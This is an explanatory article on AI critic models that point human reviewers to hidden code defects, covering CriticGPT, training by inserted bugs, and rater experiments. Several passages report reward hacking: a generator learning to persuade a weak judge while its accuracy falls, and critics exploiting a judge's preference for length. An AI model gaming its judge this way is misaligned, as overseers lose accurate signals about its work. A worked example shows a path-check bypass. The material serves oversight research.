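# AI critics that point human reviewers to hidden defects before approval

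## What is an AI critic, and which defects is it meant to find?

An AI critic is a language model that reads a finished piece of work and writes comments naming its flaws, before a person decides whether to accept the work. The work is usually code, increasingly written by another language model, called the generator. A critic that comments on code changes is also called an AI reviewer. Such reviewers are now common. In a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company, 93 per cent had seen an AI review bot comment on code they were reviewing (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for one commercial reviewer, describes a typical arrangement in which the system attaches comments to particular lines, labels each by severity, and neither approves nor blocks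 the change. Approval is "still a human call", according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*.

### Who approves, and what a quick look misses

The person who approves may be a rater, whom an AI company pays to judge or compare model outputs. The company then trains its model towards the outputs that raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Or the person may be a developer reviewing a pull request, a code change that a colleague or an AI system proposes to merge into the project. If a rater overlooks a flaw, the model may learn to repeat it, whereas a developer's oversight lets one defect into one product. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warned in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if evaluators do not check carefully, a model might learn to give answers that look good to them but are systematically flawed.

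*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that reading the changed code, working out what it should do and running the relevant tests take far more effort than clicking approve. Among the developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed, 41 per cent felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35 per cent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. For people who rate ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes a different problem, which is that the model's mistakes become subtler and harder to spot as it becomes more accurate. Some firms have concluded that people should leave the process altogether. The software company StrongDM, for example, instructs its AI agents that humans must not review the code. By contrast, the Debian project, which maintains a version of Linux, requires human review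 of every change.

A latent defect is a flaw that does not show at approval and causes harm later or only in rare conditions. A short inspection mostly checks whether the work looks right at the time, so it misses harm that comes later. *RLHS* (2025) reports that when people judge an AI adviser at the end of a conversation, their verdict often misrepresents how useful the advice was. Models ended up better aligned with users' goals when evaluators first saw a simulation of what followed from the advice. Reviewers can also miss harm caused by a single detail. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people checking an AI agent's record of its steps missed small errors with large effects. Other defects harm someone outside the review, such as the developer who has to change the code next year.

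### One line that looks safe

Here is a case small enough to work through. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked programmers for a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses access to anything outside the directory "/safedir". McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's critic CriticGPT, print an answer to this task by the model GPT-4. The answer first converts the requested path to its absolute form, which removes any ".." (the notation for "go up one directory"). It then applies this test:

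`if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir)`

If the path does not start with "/safedir", the function raises an error. Otherwise it opens the file.

| Requested path | Should it open? | Does it pass the test? |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | yes | yes |
| /etc/passwd | no | no |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | no | no |
| /safedir_private/x | no | yes |
| /safedir/link, a symbolic link to /etc/passwd | no | yes |

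Someone trying out the function would probably request a permitted file and a forbidden one, and perhaps try the ".." trick. The function handles all of these correctly. The code also looks careful, with explanatory comments and its own named error for forbidden access. But `startswith` only compares characters, so it accepts "/safedir_private/x", which begins with "/safedir". The fifth path gets through because it uses a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, and the function doesn't check where the link leads.

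CriticGPT's comment on the line was useful because it was specific. It identified the `startswith` test as insecure, described both ways around it (links and similarly named directories) and proposed a replacement, `os.path.commonpath`, which compares whole directory names. A reader can confirm the flaw in a minute by requesting "/safedir_private/x". The proposed fix also needs checking, because `commonpath` alone blocks similarly named directories but not links. The function must also find out where links lead, which Python's `os.path.realpath` does. The rest of the critique was weaker. One comment criticized the function for opening files only for reading, though the task required nothing more, and McAleese and colleagues concede that the critic overstated the severity of these other issues.

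Human programmers make the same mistake, with or without help. Perry and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it opened files inside "/safedir", and graded security separately. Only four people in each group wrote a secure answer, which was 12 per cent of the 33 participants with an AI assistant and 29 per cent of the 14 without, so the gap is weak evidence about assistants. More importantly, 30 per cent of the assisted participants wrote a function that worked on permitted files but was insecure. The assistant, a 2022 model, often wrote code that checked only how the path began.

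### Three kinds of latent defect

The simplest kind of hidden defect is wrong behaviour in a case nobody tested, and that case can be a common one. A developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after merging the change.

Security flaws could count as a special case of this. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which presents a set of test problems for AI reviewers, lists security and privacy among its "functional" defects, but under their own heading. The separate heading makes sense because a flaw's rarity doesn't protect against an attacker. A bug triggered by one request in a million will rarely affect ordinary use, but an attacker looks for that request and sends it on purpose. For example, an attacker may ask for "/safedir_private/x" even if no honest user ever does.

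A maintainability problem leaves behaviour correct but makes the code harder to understand or change. Some papers call it an evolvability defect; *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) contrasts these longer-term concerns with defects that can make a system fail when it runs. Duplicated code is the standard example. If a developer later fixes a bug in the original function without knowing about the copy, the bug remains in the copy. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the new functions in each pull request with those already in the project and scored the request by its closest match. AI agents averaged 0.2867 and humans 0.1532, where a higher score means closer duplication. Reviewers nonetheless showed less anger and disgust in their comments on the agents' work, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers overlook the duplication. That inference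 is weaker than the duplication scores, since a reviewer may well notice a copy and stay polite about it. The two results also come from different samples, with the scores based on 617 pull requests in a single project and the comments drawn from 3,858 pull requests across many projects.

### Tests, analysers and scores

Other tools also inspect code before a person approves it, and a critic differs from each of them in what it gives that person.

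A test suite runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Passing tests are solid evidence that the code handles those inputs correctly, but they don't cover other inputs. In the study by Perry and colleagues, one participant working on a different task took insecure code from the assistant, wrote tests for it, saw them pass and submitted it.

A static analyser examines code without running it, using fixed rules that cover only what whoever wrote them thought of. It is good at catching known patterns in large amounts of code, as OpenAI grants in *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026), a post defending its choice not to start its own security reviewer from an analyser's findings. OpenAI argues that an analyser can detect a check but usually cannot determine whether the check is good enough. The company has a product to sell, but the "/safedir"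 flaw supports its argument. GitHub's analyser CodeQL has a rule for this exact mistake in Java, and GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability* gives it a security severity of 9.3. Yet the help page for a related Python rule, GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, labels as "GOOD" an example that tests whether a path starts with "/server/static/images", with no closing slash. A request that resolves to "/server/static/images_private/x" would pass.

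Other models only give a score. Saunders and colleagues trained a model both to answer yes or no to whether a text has flaws and to write a criticism of it. A reader given only a yes still has to search for the flaw, whereas a criticism shows her where to look. A bare number may be enough for training a generator. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, add that over-sensitivity is tolerable in a scorer used for training, but people need to be able to trust a reviewer whose comments they read. A more speculative argument for written comments concerns a common vulnerability that no human knows about. Human labels of "secure" and "insecure" cannot teach a scorer to detect it, but Saunders and colleagues suggest that a critic might still describe it, and a person who read the description could confirm that it was real.

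### Marking a review of ten comments

Suppose that a pull request lets customers download their invoices and contains eight real defects. An AI reviewer posts ten comments:

| Number | What the comments point to | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | four different real defects, one of them a faulty path check | correct findings |
| 3 | a vague variable name, a spelling mistake, a stray blank line | nitpicks |
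| 2 | a crash on empty invoices and a missing login check, neither of which the code has | hallucinated bugs |
| 1 | a refusal to open invoices older than ten years, which the company wants | false alarm about intent |

Recall is the share of real defects that the reviewer finds, here 4 out of 8, or 50 per cent. Precision is the share of its comments that point to real defects, here 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent. A false alarm is a comment about something that is not a defect. This review has three, counting hallucinated bugs (descriptions of problems the code does not have). A nitpick is true but too minor to be worth the reader's time. Counting the three nitpicks as hits would raise this review's precision to 70 per cent, so a published precision figure means little unless readers know how nitpicks were counted.

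Improving one measure tends to worsen the other. If the reviewer had posted only the two comments it was most sure of, and both were right, precision would have risen to 100 per cent and recall would have dropped to 25 per cent. Recall is also much harder to measure. The total of eight defects was made up for this example, and nobody has a complete list of the defects in real code. Researchers have to plant defects themselves or rely on those that somebody has already found.

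### Why a named flaw should be easier to check

Critics are meant to help because, as Saunders and colleagues write, "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". In one of their practice tasks, the question is a list of conditions, each of the form "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the answer marks each letter true or false in a way that is supposed to satisfy every condition. If the list has 200 conditions, a person working without help has to check all 200 before approving the answer. If a critic names one condition that the answer breaks, the person only has to check that condition to reject the answer.

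They generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much computation they need. Let the person be a checker with limited time and the critic a searcher without limits. Write V(a, c) = 1 if the person, shown answer a and criticism c, can confirm that c names a real flaw. An answer is then acceptable when no criticism succeeds against it:

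accept a if, for every c, V(a, c) = 0

The person only has to judge the critic's criticisms, not search for c. In principle, this lets a person supervise answers to harder problems than they could check alone.

The formula's "for every c" holds only if the critic would have found any successful criticism that existed, and no real critic is that good. A reader who confirms a comment has therefore found a defect, but she can't conclude from a lack of comments that there are none. Some comments also take longer to judge than others. A single request for "/safedir_private/x" proves the path flaw. But to dismiss a false comment, such as one saying that a function "may fail under heavy load", the reader has to satisfy herself that no load will break it, which can take longer than confirming a true comment.

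False alarms and nitpicks could undo the critic's benefit, because each one uses up time the critic was supposed to save. OpenAI also reports that raters sometimes make mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem. Comments draw attention to the lines they mark, so a reviewer may read the other lines less closely than she would have without the critic. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, since a team could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

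The remaining doubt is whether a critic shares the generator's blind spots, the kinds of defect that a given model or person regularly misses. A model that writes a prefix check because such checks pass for safe in its training data may miss the flaw when it reviews the same line as a critic. In the "/safedir" case, GPT-4 wrote the flawed line and a critic from the same family of models caught it. But McAleese and colleagues included that case as an illustration, and one example doesn't show how often a model catches its own kind of mistake.

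## How is a critic trained and run?

Any modern chat model will list flaws in a piece of code when asked, so a critic can exist without special training. Training affects which flaws it lists, how many of them are real, and whether a reader can follow the explanation. The main difficulty is deciding which criticisms are good, because the people available to judge them are often the same people who miss the flaws.

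### Learning from human examples

Saunders and colleagues worked mostly with summaries. A typical task was to summarise the setting of a short story in a paragraph. They collected their training data in three rounds:

1. People wrote questions about a text and answered them, and the model learned to answer by imitating them.
2. The model answered more questions. People wrote criticisms of its answers, each about one specific problem, and an answer that drew no criticism counted as flawless.
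3. The model, now trained on those criticisms too, wrote between 8 and 16 of its own for each answer, and people marked which were valid and helpful.

After each round, the researchers trained a single model on all the data collected so far. For summaries, the final training set held about 15,000 human criticisms, 31,000 yes-or-no labels for whether an answer had a flaw, and 42,000 judgements of model-written criticisms. One example uses a fan story about "king Steve" from the video game Minecraft. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

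The same model was deliberately used for every task, so that the critic would have learned anything the generator had learned that was relevant to its mistakes. To help a person review an answer, the model wrote eight criticisms with varying degrees of randomness. The person saw them with duplicates removed, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness.

This critic produced a criticism even of a perfect answer, because every training example of a criticism began with "Yes", meaning that the answer had a flaw. Users had to check its separate yes-or-no score to decide whether to request a criticism. Because the critic was trained by imitation, it was also unlikely to write a criticism that no human labeller would have written.

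### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

Saunders and colleagues used the same model to give yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer was flawed and to write criticisms, so they could compare the two abilities. They chose between two answers to the same question in two ways. To test detection, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. To test explanation, the model criticised both answers, a person judged how severe each criticism was (an invalid one counted as harmless), and they kept the answer with the less severe criticism. If the first method selects better answers than the second, the model can apparently detect that some answers are flawed without being able to describe the flaw.

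Detection did better than explanation on summaries and on the lists of true-or-false conditions described earlier. For summaries, the gap was about as wide in large models as in small ones. Explanation did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. The comparison is slightly unfair in both directions. Explanation benefits from a person filtering out bad criticisms during its test, while detection may succeed for reasons unrelated to flaws. For instance, the model might recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this labeller tends to make mistakes.

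A developer who can't find the flaw behind a warning must either trust the warning blindly or approve the code despite it. If the developer's ratings are used to train the generator, approval also teaches it to repeat the flaw.

McAleese and colleagues looked for the same gap in code and got more confusing results. They trained classifiers to detect whether someone had inserted a bug into a program, then selected the tenth of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the bug in about 54 per cent of these cases, so a model's yes-or-no answer is a poor measure of what it could explain. They left the question of the gap to later work.

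More recent evidence from mathematics shows that models can correctly reject a proof but misidentify what is wrong with it. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts mark 888 proofs written by language models, then asked other models to judge each proof and give reasons. On invalid proofs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting scored 73.3 out of 100 when only the verdict counted, and 55.1 when its reasons also had to agree with the experts'. The average drop across eleven models was 12.3 points. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best model, and proofs are not code, but the same failure in any review would send the author looking for the problem in the wrong place.

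### Bugs inserted on purpose

Whereas the critic of Saunders and colleagues imitated human examples, CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues built from a GPT-4 model, learned from people's rankings of critiques. Most of its training began with sabotage. A contractor took a real ChatGPT answer and edited a subtle bug into it. In their illustration, a function should return n empty lists, and the original line is correct:

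`return [[] for _ in range(n)]`

The contractor changes it to this:

`return [[]] * n`

Both versions appear to return n empty lists, but the second returns the same list n times, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and ran an existing critic on the altered code. If the critic found the bug too easily, the contractor had to try a bug that was harder to find. The target was a bug that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts, although nobody enforced this strictly.

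Next, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered code: three written by models and the contractor's own description of the bug. For each critique, the contractor recorded whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, then gave it an overall rating relative to the others. (Contractors tended to overrate their own critiques.) A reward model learned to predict these overall ratings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. When the critic is used, a search step generates several critiques of different lengths and picks one.

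The inserted bug makes critiques much easier to rank correctly. Without it, contractors have to rank critiques when they don't know what is wrong with the code. They may prefer the better-written critique, accept an obscure claim they can't check, or fail to notice that all the critiques missed the worst problem. Code without an inserted bug also often has no severe problem to find. With an inserted bug, contractors can at least determine whether a critique mentions it. They agreed with one another about that more than about whether a critique was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a known bug.

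McAleese and colleagues also trained some critics only on comparisons for unaltered code. These did far worse on both natural and inserted bugs, probably because contractors disagreed so much about unaltered code that the reward model learned little from their comparisons. GPT-4 graded this test in place of people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers estimate, by rough extrapolation, that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT does without its search step.

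The natural bugs in these experiments were ones that a rater had already noticed in a ChatGPT answer. They were less severe than the inserted bugs and easier for people to catch. The inserted bugs reflect a person's idea of a subtle mistake, which may differ from the mistakes a model makes. Before the search step was added, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Neither set represents the defects that matter most here, which are those a model made by itself and nobody has noticed.

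McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could take over inserting bugs. *Sphinx* (2026) does something similar for pull requests. A language model reads the purpose of a past pull request and writes its own version of the code. The system compares this version with the merged code and turns the differences into review comments. Checklists based on such comments then provide the reward for training a reviewer, with a control on length. This is cheaper than paying contractors, but the labels are less certain, since code can differ from the merged version without being wrong, and the merged version may also have bugs.

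### Reading the repository and running the code

CriticGPT trained on altered answers that averaged about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it could not open other files. Many real defects span several files. For example, a pull request might change a function that decides whether a user may perform some operation. The new function may be sensible on its own, while code in another file still relies on the old behaviour and now lets unauthorized users perform the operation. A critic that sees only the changed lines can at best guess at this defect.

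According to Trębacz and colleagues, most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines, sometimes with a little surrounding code, which is fast. In their tests at OpenAI, GPT-5 found many high-impact problems this way but also raised many false alarms. When they let it read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. They gave it repository access and code execution together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one helped. Training the model specifically for review improved it further.

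The human grades behind such comparisons are also not fully reliable. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Trębacz had more than once dismissed a comment on their own code, then found after an hour's work that the reviewer was right.

OpenAI's reviewer also takes written guidelines, which can range from "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues" to a request for as many findings as possible. A team can store its own guidelines in the repository.

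For its reviewer, Copilot code review, GitHub (2025) combined the model's comments with findings from two static analysers, CodeQL and ESLint. *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (GitHub, 2026) announced the general release of a version in which the model fetches related code, directory listings and references as it needs them.

Access alone doesn't make a good reviewer, however. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes what happened when engineers replaced the reviewer's search tools with better-maintained ones from a general coding assistant. In internal tests, reviews cost more and caught fewer problems. The tools had come with instructions suited to an assistant that needs to understand a whole project, so the reviewer browsed widely, and everything it read stayed in its working context. The engineers rewrote the instructions to follow the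 habits of a human reviewer:

1. Start from the changed lines and form a specific question, such as whether any caller relies on the old behaviour.
2. Search for the files and functions that could answer it.
3. Read only the relevant lines.
4. Decide whether there is a real problem.

With these instructions, the average review in production cost about 20 per cent less, at the same quality. GitHub saw no comparable gain when it tried the same approach in the general assistant.

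Anthropic documents a process in which several agents read the change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A separate step checks every candidate problem against how the code actually behaves, to remove false alarms. The system then merges duplicates and ranks the remaining problems by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average. Repository owners can add a file of instructions that every agent receives. One suggested rule requires any claim about the code's behaviour to cite a file and line, because a critic may otherwise infer what a function does from its name.

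A reviewer that reads beyond the changed code can find defects that the pull request didn't cause. In one example from Anthropic, a reviewer checking a change to encryption code in TrueNAS, a storage system, found an older bug nearby that silently wiped stored encryption keys from memory at every sync. Companies pick their best examples for announcements, so this shows only that such finds are possible. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tested review agents on 1,800 tasks, found that bugs were still harder to detect when they required reasoning across separate parts of the code. Agents also sometimes believed a misleading pull request description, so a reviewer that reads more has more chances to be misled.

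### Critics that train models and critics that people read

Companies also use critics to train generators, with no person reading the comments. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this job needs a different system from the one developers see. Training can tolerate more false alarms, and the critic can be given extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the author intended. In the invoice example, the company's requirements would have shown the critic that refusing to open very old invoices was correct. A reviewer of ordinary pull requests often has only an incomplete description.

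Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, explain why false alarms matter less in training than accepted errors. Accepting a wrong answer teaches the generator that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, either after hearing only the answering model's defense or after also hearing a critic. In three of five pairings of models, the critic reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right answers about as often as they did without it. In the other two pairings, the critic didn't help. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges did much less checking of their own after hearing it.

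False alarms still do some harm in training. Trębacz and colleagues worry that a generator trained hard against a critic will start writing overcautious or stylised code that satisfies the critic but annoys users. The generator may also learn to exploit the critic's mistakes.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems with known answers, but based its reward on the verdicts of a weaker model that never changed. As training went on, the Gemini model got better at convincing the weaker model, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems fell.

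They then had the same model play a second role, as a critic that argued against each solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times on each problem. If r is the share of votes in favour of the solution, the rewards were:

generator: r  critic: 1 − r

With the critic in place, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7 per cent, slightly higher than the 72.6 per cent reached without the critic. Accuracy reached 77.3 per cent with training on the true answers.

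The formula rewards the critic as much for talking the judge out of a right answer as for exposing a wrong one. In early runs the critiques grew longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but the critiques sometimes couldn't explain enough. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

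Critics for human readers can have a milder version of the same problem. CriticGPT's reward came from contractors' rankings, and Anthropic tunes its reviewer using developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on either signal could favour convincing comments over correct ones, especially when a comment takes an hour to check.

### Rewarding the explanation as well as the verdict

Verdicts are easier to grade than explanations, and a critic trained only on verdicts can learn to make up its reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found this weakness in their own method. Their critic lists the problems in a proof and then gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If s is the experts' score and s′ the critic's, the main part of its reward was:

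R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Suppose the experts gave a proof 0 because step 4 divides by zero. A critic that points to step 4 and gives 0 earns the full reward of 1. So does a critic that invents an error in step 2 and gives 0. To separate them, Shao and colleagues trained another model on experts' ratings of critiques. It checks whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score, and its own rating, R_meta, multiplies the reward:

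R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format only checks that the critique has the required layout. If R_meta is 0 for the invented error, the second critic now gets no reward. The average quality of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the critic had been trained to produce critiques that the same model measuring this quality would accept, so some of the gain may reflect what that model happens to accept.

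Kong and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training one critic on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons, then testing both against experts' verdicts on 94 proofs that neither had seen. The critic trained on verdicts alone correctly rejected 67.3 per cent of the invalid proofs and the one trained on both rejected 72.1 per cent, up from 51.6 per cent before any training. The difference between the two critics is fewer than five proofs. This test also graded only verdicts, so it suggests that rewarding good reasons helps a critic detect errors, but it doesn't measure whether the reasons improved.

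With code, running the program can supply part of the answer. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a critic on what happened when each program ran. For a failed program, the quantity that training minimises is roughly:

−log p(correct verdict) + β · max(0, m − (s_pass − s_fail)) − γ · log p(correct type of failure)

The first term rewards the right verdict. The second applies when some attempts at a task passed and others failed, and pushes the critic to score a passing program at least m higher than a failing one. The third rewards naming the type of failure, such as a timeout or a failed check. β and γ weight the second and third terms. The third term tests the critic's explanation, but only coarsely, since "failed check" doesn't tell a developer which line to fix. It also covers only failures that occurred when the program ran, so the "/safedir" function would count as correct unless a test requested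 a path like "/safedir_private/x".

*ExecCritic* (2026), a separate project despite the name, trains a model to write a test instead of a comment. The model earns a reward only if the test fails on the faulty code and passes on a correct repair, and it earns more if the test also distinguishes good repairs from bad ones. A developer can run the test instead of judging an argument.

Another approach rewards a critique if it leads to a better answer. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that this isn't enough by itself. Critics trained only on the results of revision got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind. This makes sense because a critic that approves everything never spoils a right answer, while one that objects to everything gives every wrong answer another chance. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026)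 therefore keeps the reward for a correct verdict and adds a bonus based on how many of several revised answers are right. The bonus improved both the model's critiques and its own answers.

Success at revision is still an indirect measure of a critique's quality, because a capable generator may repair its work after a vague critique that would have been no use to a human reviewer. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tries a stricter reward, in which a judge sees the critique and the revision together and checks whether the critique named a real weakness and whether that weakness improved.

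## Do people find more defects when they see a critic's comments?

In two experiments at OpenAI, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024, paid raters who saw a critic's comments reported more flaws than those who worked alone. The critics were far weaker than today's models, but Elasky and colleagues still cited these two experiments in 2026 as the evidence that critiques help people find flaws. Later experiments, most of which tested other kinds of AI help, had more mixed results.

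### Summaries with planted flaws

Saunders and colleagues asked raters to list as many different flaws in a summary as they could, mark each flaw's severity, and rate the summary from 1 to 7. For each question, six raters reviewed one summary each. Three of them also saw up to eight comments from the critic, which they could adopt with one click and then edit. The raters had no time limit.

Raters with the critic reported about 50 per cent more flaws. On summaries written by the model, they found at least one flaw in 78 per cent of cases, against 54 per cent without help, and their average rating was 4.9 instead of 5.6. The reviews took about as long as before. An earlier trial varied the number of comments:

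| Comments shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws reported per summary |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| four | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| eight | 6.26 | 1.31 |

Most of the additional flaws people reported were minor, and most were omissions from the summary. Reports of major and critical flaws also rose, but by less.

A longer list of flaws could just mean that raters accepted false comments. They edited only 15.3 per cent of the comments they adopted, so they may not have examined them closely. To test whether raters were finding real flaws, Saunders and colleagues used deliberately misleading summaries. Each writer planted a subtle flaw, recorded it, and later judged whether other people's reviews had found it.

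Raters found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time with the critic and 27 per cent without. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 18-point gap is roughly two and a half times its own standard error and unlikely to be chance. The writers judged 71 per cent of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73 per cent of the unassisted raters'. Assisted raters wrote more valid criticisms per summary (0.96 compared with 0.62), and the percentages imply that they also wrote more invalid ones (about 0.39 compared with 0.23).

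This is good evidence that the comments helped people find real flaws, though even with help they missed more than half of the planted ones. It is weaker evidence that comments would help on hard tasks, because most summaries took ten minutes or less to review and a patient rater could have found the flaws by reading more of the text. The critic was also trained on criticisms written by the same pool of raters, so it may have helped partly by pointing out what a more careful rater would have noticed.

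### Reviewing code from the critic's draft

McAleese and colleagues ran their experiment with the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and look things up in manuals. Some wrote critiques from scratch, while others started from a CriticGPT draft, which they could keep, edit, cut or extend. This second group often deleted some of CriticGPT's comments and left others unchanged, but added their own less often.

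Other contractors then compared these critiques against a known bug, as in the critic's training, without knowing who or what had written each one. McAleese and colleagues published most of the results as bar charts without exact values, but the order is clear:

| Measure | Person alone | Person with CriticGPT | CriticGPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bugs caught | fewest | about as many as CriticGPT | many more than a person alone |
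| Critiques that missed no severe problem | fewest | about as many as CriticGPT | many more than a person alone |
| Hallucinated bugs and nitpicks | fewest | in between | most |

People added little to what the critic found and mainly removed false or trivial comments. This was still valuable because CriticGPT made more false claims when the researchers adjusted it to catch more problems, and no setting of the model alone did as well on both measures as a person working with it.

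McAleese and colleagues give three reasons the contractors did badly alone, in order of importance: they wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes didn't know the Python library in question, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The first reason suggests that stricter instructions might have closed part of the gap without a critic. McAleese and colleagues present the contractors only as typical of the workers who rate ChatGPT, and expect that some people could outperform the models.

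The contractors also said which critiques they preferred overall. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to an unassisted person's in 62.8 per cent of comparisons, and an assisted person's to an unassisted person's in 60.4 per cent. They also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ordinary ChatGPT's in 62.7 per cent. OpenAI reported this comparison with ChatGPT in its announcement, and it is easy to confuse with the comparison with unassisted people because both figures round to 63 per cent. OpenAI also wrote there that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure is how often another contractor preferred the assisted person's critique, so 50 per cent would mean no difference. It doesn't mean that assisted people caught 60 per cent more bugs.

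Neither experiment tested defects that span several files, because each summary covered a single text and the code answers were short. McAleese and colleagues also did not study bugs spread across many lines, which are harder to point to and explain.

### Answers once rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic on ChatGPT's training data. They took a large set of answers that one rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code, and had a version of CriticGPT without the search step critique each one. Whenever the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24 per cent of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. When other raters reviewed answers called flawless again without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6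 per cent.

The two groups of answers differed from the start, so the fourfold gap between 24 and 6 per cent can't be attributed to assistance alone. The critic had selected the answers in one group, while the comparison group included answers in which the critic would have found nothing wrong.

Selection alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose 1,000 answers were rated flawless, but 60 of them (6 per cent) are bad enough for any second rater to mark down. If the critic flags 250 answers, including all 60 bad ones, second raters who never see a critique will mark down 60 of the 250, or 24 per cent. A real critic is unlikely to select that well, so reading the critiques probably made some difference too. But some of that difference may have been harmful, since a persuasive false comment can lead a rater to mark down a good answer.

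A cleaner experiment would use only the answers the critic flagged, show the critique to a random half of the raters, and have experts determine which answers were flawed. The existing result supports using critics more narrowly, to choose which answers deserve a second look. Sorting the answers by the reward model's scores for their critiques made this more efficient, with more real problems and fewer hallucinated ones.

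### From better ratings to a better model

Neither experiment trained a model on ratings from people who had seen critiques. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would be to train one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, then compare the code they write. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

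They also explain that the assumption could fail because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new ones. A consistent bias does more damage in training than scattered mistakes. Suppose raters overlook a quarter of insecure path checks, more or less at random. Secure code still gets higher ratings on average, so the model can learn to write it. Now suppose every rater sees CriticGPT's complaint that the "/safedir" function opens files only for reading. If raters accept the complaint, they will repeatedly mark down correct code, and the model will learn to open files for writing when nobody asked it to.

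McAleese and colleagues also don't know how many false alarms a training process can tolerate in exchange for finding more real bugs. To find out, they would have to repeat the data collection and training at each setting of the critic. The closest evidence is the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues described earlier, in which training with a critic kept accuracy near its peak. The judge in that experiment was a language model, which may react to critiques differently from a person.

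People may notice a problem and still not change their rating. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who had rated teaching videos saw an AI judge's assessments, some containing planted errors, and could then revise their own ratings. They disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors but only 10 per cent of the correct assessments, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Yet they revised only 17 per cent of their ratings after a correct assessment and 21 per cent after an incorrect one. Keeping a rating is often the right response to an incorrect assessment, but experts who also rarely revise after correct ones can't gain much from them. Saunders and colleagues' raters did lower their scores when they saw critiques, perhaps because they had not already committed to a rating.

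### Choosing the correct answer

Both OpenAI teams also tried a stricter test, in which people had to choose the better of two answers. Neither found a clear benefit from the critic.

Before they settled on counting flaws, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques helped one person agree with the combined judgement of five unassisted people, which they treated as the correct answer. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement. The model's critiques produced a small improvement that could have been due to chance, although people made their choices faster. The researchers dropped the task because it needed too much labelling to show an effect.

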